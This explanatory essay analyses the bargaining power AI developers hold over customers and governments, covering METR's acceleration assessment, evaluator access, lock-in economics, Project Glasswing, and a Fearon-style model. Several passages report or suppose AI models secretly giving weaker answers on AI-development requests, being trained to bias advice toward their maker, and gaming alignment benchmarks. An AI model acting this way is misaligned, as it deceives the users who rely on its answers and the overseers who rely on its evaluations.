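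According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

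METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR team held this view, but they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result. Progress on open-ended work may be slower.

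The quantitative part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

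METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

Outsiders could not have reached the same estimate from released products. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, observes that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's Claude Mythos being a single jump and the pace otherwise staying the same. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He argues that the internal models rule this out. A town that judged next year's system by past product launches could therefore expect too little of it and sign a long contract at today's price when a much better or cheaper system was only months away.

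Anthropic's own public statements gave outsiders only part of the information it had. Its public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little, but readers could not tell how close to 2 the company thought the figure was.

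Anthropic's safety policy sets consequences if AI rapidly accelerates the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

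### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative before the assessment was published. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, which someone negotiating a long contract would want to see.

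METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

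That reason may be sincere and also serve Anthropic's interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing a method for going faster would work against that. Keeping the method secret also protects the company's lead.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that withholding the evidence made them hard to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

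White's reason explains why Anthropic would not publish the evidence. It is a weaker reason for refusing to show the evidence to a committee in confidence, unless the company fears a leak. When Anthropic would not show Byrne the evidence, he thought worse of the company, much as the sceptical town does. He also has tools that a town lacks, since legislatures can compel companies to produce documents. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

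Voluntary disclosure has also earned Anthropic some trust. In a separate post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming things about itself that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When a company has information it cannot safely publish, an outside evaluator can in principle inspect it and report only the conclusions. How well this works depends on the evaluator's access and on who controls the report.

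Anthropic's terms have become less restrictive. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

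Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of employees, aiming to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

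OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements bring the evaluators closer to what the company knows. The public gains less. In the acceleration assessment, METR saw the evidence, but readers mostly got its conclusion. This matters more because experts do not agree on how to interpret such evidence. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is still too immature for evaluators simply to "verify" or "audit" a company's claims. On her view, safety standards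 cannot develop if everyone has to trust judgements they cannot examine. Other researchers need to see the evidence to dispute an evaluator's interpretation.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. METR has also published unwelcome findings, such as its judgment in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026).

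METR's record is reasonable evidence against the charge that it is too friendly, but METR still lacks the authority of a government supervisor. A bank cannot refuse entry to its supervisors, whereas Anthropic chose to admit METR and could change its mind. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

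Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

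An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs to protect some information, and a researcher can break a legitimate rule for good reasons. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators. A formal right of access is less useful if the people who could explain the data hesitate to do so.

### How developers trained their models, and whose side the advice takes

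Customers can question a released model as often as they like, but they cannot see how its developer trained it. Anthropic says training information is too commercially sensitive to publish. Developers know what they tried to teach a model but may be unsure what it learned. Cotra notes that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them.

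This matters for bargaining because people ask AI systems for advice on questions in which the developer has a stake. A firm may ask which model to buy or how hard it would be to switch, a councillor whether a data centre would be good for the town, and a voter whether a proposed AI law makes sense. A developer could train its model to favour the answers that suit it, or give the model hidden instructions to do so. This bias could also arise unintentionally, for instance if the training data contained a lot of the developer's own material.

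An adviser that understates the value of a firm's alternative to a deal could harm the firm as much as a dishonest opponent could, and the firm would have less reason to suspect the adviser.

A small bias would be hard to notice. Suppose a neutral adviser would recommend its maker's product in 50% of close comparisons, and a biased one would do so in 52%. Telling the two apart reliably would take several thousand comparable answers, but an ordinary customer sees only a handful, each of which looks reasonable. Across a million decisions, the bias would produce 20,000 extra recommendations.

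Competition provides some defence against biased advice, because a customer can put the same question to a rival's model, and a developer caught rigging its advice could lose many customers. This works well when developers' interests conflict, as they do over which model a customer should buy, but less well when their interests coincide. Every developer might prefer lower taxes on AI and more firms automating their work, so another developer's model could be biased in the same direction on those subjects.

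In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used 660 prompts to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including the simplest form of this bias, a preference for the developer's own products. They concluded that some models had this preference. On its own, the result is weak evidence for the larger worry that a model might mislead a town about a contract or a voter about a law, because promoting a brand in conversation is much milder and developers have since replaced the models tested.

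### What developers learn from their customers

When a model runs on its developer's machines, customers' requests pass through those machines. Depending on the contract and privacy law, the developer may be able to learn which tasks a firm has handed over to the model, how the firm's use grows, and whether it cuts back when the price rises. This information could help the developer estimate how much the firm would lose without the model.

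A developer's ignorance of a customer's alternatives can protect that customer. Take the earlier contract, which is worth 100 to a firm and costs the developer 20 to fulfil, and suppose the developer offers every firm the same take-it-or-leave-it price. Two-thirds of the firms could gain 40 from another tool, so they will pay at most 60. The other third have no alternative and would pay up to 100. If the developer cannot tell them apart, it does best to charge everyone 60 and earn 40 from each. If it charged 100, it would earn 80 from each firm without an alternative and nothing from the rest, an average of about 27 per firm.

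Now suppose that the developer can tell from usage data which firms have no alternative. It can charge those firms 100 and the rest 60. Firms with an alternative are no worse off, but those without one, which already depend on the developer most, lose the entire 40 that they used to gain.

The example does not show how far developers use data in this way, and it assumes that they can charge different customers different prices. That is harder for ordinary subscriptions, which have published prices, than for large negotiated contracts. Customers can also limit what the developer learns. A contract can forbid the developer to keep a customer's requests or use them to set prices, although the customer may struggle to check that the developer complies. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends the model's developer no requests.

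A developer may also have sold similar systems to hundreds of towns, and so know what they paid, how quickly their use grew and how many left after the first year. A town negotiating its first contract has only its own estimates, unless other towns share what they paid, which their contracts may forbid.

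## Access: deciding who may use the strongest systems and on what terms

Even a town that knew everything about an AI system would need the developer's permission to use it. Control of access is the ability to grant, price, limit or withdraw use of a system that others rely on. A developer that runs a model on its own machines keeps this control for as long as the customer uses the model, unlike a shop, which loses control of its goods when it sells them. The customer may also come to need the model more over time.

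### Lock-in and hold-up

Suppose the firm from the earlier example needs an AI system for two years. Each year the developer's model is worth 100 to the firm and costs the developer 20 to supply, while another tool would gain the firm 40. Before using either product, the firm must spend 30 to connect it to company records and train staff, and none of that work carries over to the other product.

1. Before signing, the firm faces the same set-up cost either way, so the cost does not affect the bargain. The two sides agree on a price of 40 for the first year.
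2. The firm does the set-up work for the developer's model.
3. At the end of the year, the firm could still move to the other tool, but it would have to spend another 30. Its outside option for the second year has fallen from 40 to 10.
4. The developer reopens the terms. An even split of what remains now leaves the firm with a gain of 45, so the price rises to 55.

The firm is locked in because its earlier commitments have made it costly to change supplier. When the developer uses this lock-in to get better terms for itself, economists call it hold-up.

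A firm that expects the increase can protect itself by insisting on a first-year price of 25, which offsets the extra 15 in the second year. It could also fix the price for both years, though this fails if another clause lets the developer change the terms or retire the model. Or it could make its software easier to move. If spending 10 at the start cut the later cost of switching from 30 to 5, the second-year price would be 42.50, a saving of 12.50 on that year's price. Customers who compare only first-year prices, or who cannot negotiate, have none of these protections.

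Hold-up can hurt the developer too. Suppose the firm could spend another 30 on tailoring its software to the model, which would raise the second-year value of the contract by 50. The firm would pay the full 30 but get only half the benefit, 25, when the two sides renegotiated. It would lose 5, so it wouldn't do the work, and the developer would miss out on a gain of 25. A developer that wants customers to build more around its models therefore has a commercial reason to offer stable terms and honour them.

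### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it considered the model too good at breaking into software. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in free usage.

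Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, so giving defenders the model first lets them repair software before attackers have anything similar. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, though only about 200 organisations had access to this model.

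On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic still divides access this way. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted.

How much the excluded organisations missed depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models they could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw to cause harm.

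Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because they used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview.

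Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Epoch AI noted that spending on the search had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview still seemed better at judging which flaws mattered, and it generally raised fewer false alarms, which saves defenders work.

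This pattern supports Anthropic's stated reason. The model's clearest advantage was in exploit development, the skill that would most worry defenders if attackers had it, and defenders without access could already search for flaws with other models. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, which it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

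### Telling a precaution from leverage

The same restriction gave Anthropic leverage, because the company could decide which security companies got the new tool and which had to compete without it. Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's best model for ordinary programming, so for two months the restriction kept other software firms from using it for work unrelated to security. A bank that wants early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if Anthropic never says so.

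A company can restrict access both as a precaution and to gain leverage. Outsiders cannot observe its motives directly, but they can check whether the restriction fits the danger. A precaution should cover the dangerous abilities and little else, apply to partners and competitors alike, and loosen when equally dangerous models become widely available. Conditions unrelated to security, such as a promise not to buy from rivals, would suggest that the company is seeking leverage.

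By these tests, Glasswing looks mostly like a precaution. Google, a direct competitor, was a launch partner, although it also invests in Anthropic. Anthropic narrowed the restriction when it released Fable 5. It also has not used scarcity to keep the price high. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is less than a third of the Preview's price and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Falling costs may explain part of the price cut.

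On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or the company may have relaxed its standard. Outsiders could not tell which. A fixed standard published in advance would have helped them judge whether the company had relaxed it.

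Anthropic's data rules show how a developer can reduce its leverage and still monitor for misuse. By default, customers of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for this monitoring. The company could also learn about its customers' businesses from the data. Anthropic plans an alternative in which the data stay on the customer's own infrastructure and automated monitoring runs there. Similarly, having an independent body decide who can join programmes like Glasswing would preserve the safety benefit of limiting access, though that body would have leverage of its own.

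Another restriction is harder to defend as a precaution. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the first version of Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. It estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic and argued that the limit avoided speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible to users, but kept it.

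Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. The objection is strong. If AI-assisted research is dangerous at any company, restricting only outsiders leaves part of the danger in place and improves Anthropic's competitive position. The restriction could still reduce risk if outsiders were more reckless than Anthropic, but showing this would require evidence about them. The small share of traffic affected doesn't answer the objection either, because few customers train large models and those who do are the most likely future rivals.

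Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, draws a wider conclusion from this episode. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects that a few companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do, and says that good intentions are no substitute for a system of governance. He also argues that safety depends on many people looking for mistakes. He proposes a well-funded research commons with its own computing power and access to the best models. This would give independent researchers an outside option, but whoever ran the commons would also have to decide whom to admit and what to forbid.

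### When the supplier is also a competitor

Many firms sell applications that send their customers' requests to a developer's model. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, Brookings Institution, 2026) cites an estimate that payments for access to models tripled in 2025 to more than $37 billion. Nine in ten companies in one group at the startup programme Y Combinator had built their products around AI from the beginning, and almost all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those three also sell their own applications, so they compete with some of their customers.

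A developer does not always gain by driving such a customer out of business. Suppose a startup sells a coding assistant for 60 per user each month, of which it pays 40 to the developer and spends 15 on everything else. The model costs the developer 20 to run, so the developer earns 20 per user. If the developer launched its own assistant with the same other costs, it would have to charge less than 55 to take those users away, because the startup could cut its price to 55 and still break even. The developer would then earn less than 20 per user. It could instead raise the startup's fee to 50. The startup could not survive at a price of 60, and the developer could serve its users directly at that price and earn 25 from each. But this works only if no other developer will supply the startup for about 40.

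Developers have a further reason to cut off a customer that is joining a rival. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding assistant. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who thought "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, a reason Ramzanali and Wheeler leave out.

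OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Cursor, another coding assistant. SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, had acquired Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, eleven weeks later, the longest notice it said its contract provided. It said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) places the decision in a long feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which had already led to a trial over Musk's $150 billion lawsuit.

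Both cases involved a customer that had joined, or seemed about to join, a rival developer. They show that developers will cut off a large, well-known product, and that its users can lose access to a model because of a dispute they have no part in. The cases are weaker evidence that developers cut off independent startups for competing with them.

Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid "unjust discrimination in pricing, speed, or quality of service". Under their rule, a developer could not cut off a customer for competing with it, slow a competitor's requests while speeding up its own, or use customers' data to copy their products. They compare this to the American rules that required railways, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve everyone on equal terms. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes similar duties on the largest online platforms, but the European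 Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

Much would depend on how a regulator interpreted "unjust". Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have refused Windsurf for joining a competitor, but it might still have cited its shortage of capacity. OpenAI would cite broken contracts. The regulator would need records of how each developer had treated other customers in the same position. A ban on discrimination also does not limit the general level of prices, because a developer could raise the price from 40 to 55 for every locked-in customer and still treat them all equally.

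### Personal agents as gateways

Developers could gain a similar position between consumers and the rest of the economy. Since mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents that can act for ordinary users. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) summarises the Open Markets Institute's November report on these agents, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026). Colville writes that the companies want one agent to handle most of what a person does online, including shopping, travel, news and dealings with the government.

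A company with that position could charge shops high commissions, favour businesses that paid for prominence, and use personal data to work out the most each buyer would pay. It could also influence what people learn about politics, or threaten to cut off access to essential services. Established technology companies start with an advantage because they can connect an agent to products that people already use. By the report's count, Google has 29 such products for its assistant and Microsoft has 18.

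Colville accepts that these risks are lower if users can easily change agents. But easy switching protects users better than it protects the businesses that sell to them. Suppose a hotel makes 30 profit on each room, and a third of its guests book only through one company's agent. The hotel would rather pay a commission of 29 than lose those guests. A rival agent with lower commissions doesn't help the hotel, because these guests don't use it. Competition between agents might return some of the commission to users through cheaper subscriptions, but the hotel would still pay the full commission.

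The market is already concentrated. France's competition authority warned in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic controlled more than 84% of the AI agent sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). That figure does not show how easily users could leave. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that AI applications may change who acts as a gatekeeper, and that rules written for today's platforms could soon be outdated.

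Some existing European rules, in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), would help keep the market open. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* explains that a dominant company that owns an operating system must let users remove its own agent unless the agent is essential. The company must also give outside agents the same access to the device's features as its own, and in some cases must show users a screen for choosing between agents. The paper notes that the Act does not cover AI models, but considers its coverage sufficient for now because it includes the cloud services they run on. These duties make it easier for a new agent to reach users, but they do less for someone whose agent has learned her habits over three years and who would have to start again with another.

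### Governments that rely on private suppliers

Few governments could replace their AI suppliers with systems of their own. According to Segal, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Even the Pentagon kept using Claude during its dispute with Anthropic.

Other countries' access depends on the US government as well as the developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that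 other public models could also find.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available. Access returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Bove calls the outcome a fragile truce (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Sobhan reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

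The episode shows that a developer does not solely control access to its own models. Customers gained nothing from this shared control, because either party could cut them off. A foreign hospital that had moved its record-keeping to Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in.

America's allies face this problem in defence. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports an argument by Emanuele Rossi of the Politeia Research Foundation that states keep their legal authority and their armies but depend on technology that they often neither develop nor own. Allies that build this technology into shared defences need to know that they will keep access to it, but the US government can withdraw that access unilaterally.

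A government that wanted to avoid American suppliers could use a Chinese model, but estimates differ on how much capability it would give up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek estimated about two months from its own tests. Both had a stake in the result, so a government would do better to test the model on the tasks it needs done.

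### Rivals and open-weight models

Most customers have far more secure access than users of Mythos Preview had, because other developers sell models that are nearly as good. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that AI models have kept improving, prices have fallen and companies have repeatedly challenged one another for the lead. It still sees structural risks to competition among the suppliers of computing power and other things that developers need.

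Anthropic's best public model has close rivals, even by Anthropic's own comparison. On a test of long programming tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 69.9% for its own Fable 5.2, 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business processes, Gemini scored 53.9% and Fable 51.4%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer model. A firm that lost access to any one of these models could do most of the same work with another.

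Switching AI providers is easiest when a customer's software only sends a model questions and receives answers. It is harder when the customer uses an agent with months of stored instructions and connections to company records, and staff have learned how it works. Firms are increasingly buying such agents.

Open-weight models offer stronger protection against being cut off, because their developers cannot take back a copy that a customer has downloaded. The best of them, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trail the leading closed models. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

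The importance of that gap depends on the customer. Of every hundred tasks on Amazon's test, Opus completed at least 20 that Ergo did not. Ergo is not a real alternative for a firm whose work resembles those 20 tasks. But a firm with easier work could switch to Ergo and save most of its bill, and Opus's developer has to consider that when it sets prices.

Running a large open-weight model also takes equipment. In late October, the French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Stored at one byte each, they would take up about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A small firm would have to rent machines and depend on a hosting company, but it could switch hosts without changing models, because any host with enough hardware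 can run the same model.

A downloaded model does not improve by itself, and its developer may decide not to release the next version. Open weights also do not resolve the conflict that Project Glasswing raised. If an open-weight model were as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting software, excluded defenders would not need Anthropic's permission, but attackers could download it the same day.

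## How a bargaining advantage compounds: a model

When a firm loses its alternative to an AI supplier, the supplier can charge it more. If the supplier spends the extra revenue on a better model, rival products may fall further behind, leaving the firm in a worse position when it next renews its contract. The advantage compounds when gains from one round of bargaining make larger gains possible in the next. The outcome is hard to predict. A firm that sees the danger might refuse the first small demand, or might give way a little each year until it has nothing left to concede. The demands might also stop on their own.

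The political scientist James Fearon worked out when each of these happens in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). He was writing about states that bargain over territory under the threat of war. Land is valuable in itself, but it also supplies soldiers and taxes, so a state that gives up a province is weaker in the next dispute. He suggested that the same problem arises when firms divide a market under the threat of a price war, or when parties negotiate an electoral system that will affect their future strength. Fearon did not write about AI, and some parts of his model fit AI developers and the public better than others.

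### A game of repeated demands

In each round, two sides divide something with a total value of 1. For AI, this could stand for everything in dispute between a developer and the public, including money, data, permissions and influence over the rules. The developer makes the demands. Five quantities describe the game:

- **x** is the developer's share. The public gets 1 − x.
- **p(x)** is the developer's chance of prevailing if relations break down, which depends on the share it already holds.
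- **c** is what a break costs the public. If c = 1, a break costs as much as one whole round is worth.
- **δ** (delta) is the weight that both sides give to the next round compared with this one. If δ = 0.9, a benefit counts for 90% of its value when it is one round away and 81% when it is two rounds away.
- **b** is how strongly today's share affects tomorrow's strength.

A round has three steps:

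1. The developer demands a new share.
2. The public accepts or breaks off relations. If it accepts, both sides enjoy their shares for that round.
3. If the public breaks off relations, one side wins everything for good. The developer wins with probability p and the public with probability 1 − p. Both pay a cost.

In Fearon's setting a break is a war, but here it could be a ban or a mass refusal to deal, either of which might succeed or fail.

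The share from the previous round determines the odds in a break, because the developer has not yet had time to use its latest gain. The public therefore chooses between resisting now and resisting later, when it will be weaker.

### The largest demand the public will accept

A side that wins a break gets 1 in every later round. With discounting, that is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9. Breaking off relations in round t is therefore worth this much to the public on average:

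(1 − p(x(t−1))) / (1−δ) − c

If the public accepts instead, it gets 1 − x(t) now and can still break next round, at the new odds:

(1 − x(t)) + δ × [(1 − p(x(t))) / (1−δ) − c]

The developer raises its demand until the two amounts are equal. If it asked for less, it would give up something it could have had. If it asked for more, it would cause a break, which destroys value. (The public can count on only its break value in the next round, because the developer will do the same calculation again.) Setting the two expressions equal and multiplying by 1−δ gives:

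(1−δ)·x(t) + δ·p(x(t)) = p(x(t−1)) + c(1−δ)²

The left side combines what the developer gains now with the strength it gains for later. The right side is the strength it already has plus an allowance for the public's wish to avoid a damaging break. Without that allowance, a developer whose strength matched its share could gain nothing.

To solve this, Fearon assumed that strength rises in a straight line with the share, within the limits of 0 and 1:

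p(x) = ½(1−b) + b·x

Equal shares then always mean equal odds. If b = 0.5, a developer that gains another tenth of the total raises its chance of prevailing by 5 percentage points. If b = 1.5, it gains 15 points. Substituting this line into the previous equation gives the next share as a function of the last one:

x(t) = A + B·x(t−1)

B = b / (1−δ+δb)

A = [½(1−b)(1−δ) + c(1−δ)²] / (1−δ+δb)

One share reproduces itself from round to round. This resting point is A/(1−B), which simplifies to:

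½ + c(1−δ)/(1−b)

When b is below 1, so is B, and the share moves towards the resting point, but it moves away when b is above 1. Fearon linked this to the old military question of whether technology favours defence or attack. If attack is easy, a little more territory makes victory much more likely, so b is high.

### Three paths from an even start

The table shows the developer's share over time when the two sides start with half each, δ is 0.9 and c is 1. The first row is a baseline in which the current share has no effect on later strength.

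| b | A | B | After 1 round | After 10 | After 20 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | Stays at 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.909 | 0.518 | 0.623 | 0.670 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.700 | Everything, after 50 rounds |
| 1.5 | −0.010 | 1.034 | 0.507 | 0.581 | 0.694 | Everything, after about 30 rounds |

When b is 0.5, the developer's gains shrink and then stop. At a share of 0.7, its chance of prevailing is only 0.6. The public could keep 0.3 forever, which is worth 3, or break off relations, which is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If the developer demanded more, the public would do better to break off relations, so the developer makes no further demands.

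When b is 1, the developer's strength always equals its share, and it takes another 0.01 in every round. At a share of 0.7, a break is worth only 2 to the public, so the public still prefers to give up a little more.

When b is 1.5, the steps grow from 0.007 in the first round to 0.013 in the twentieth. At 0.7, a break is worth only 1 to the public. The developer's share passes five-sixths in round 29. From that point the developer would be certain to prevail, so it takes the rest in round 30.

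The public would surrender a little earlier than the formula implies. Once the developer's chance of prevailing reaches 0.9, the public's expected winnings from a break are 0.1 × 10 = 1, which only covers the cost, so the public would rather hand over everything than resist. This happens in round 41 when b is 1 and in round 26 when b is 1.5.

The developer's first demand is smallest in the case that ends worst for the public. The public can see that the developer will use each concession against it, so the more a concession matters later, the less the public gives up at first. The b = 1.5 path does not overtake the b = 0.5 path until round 18. Early demands are modest both on the path that collapses and on the path that settles at 0.7, so a few years of modest demands from AI developers would be poor evidence either that the public's position is safe or that it will collapse.

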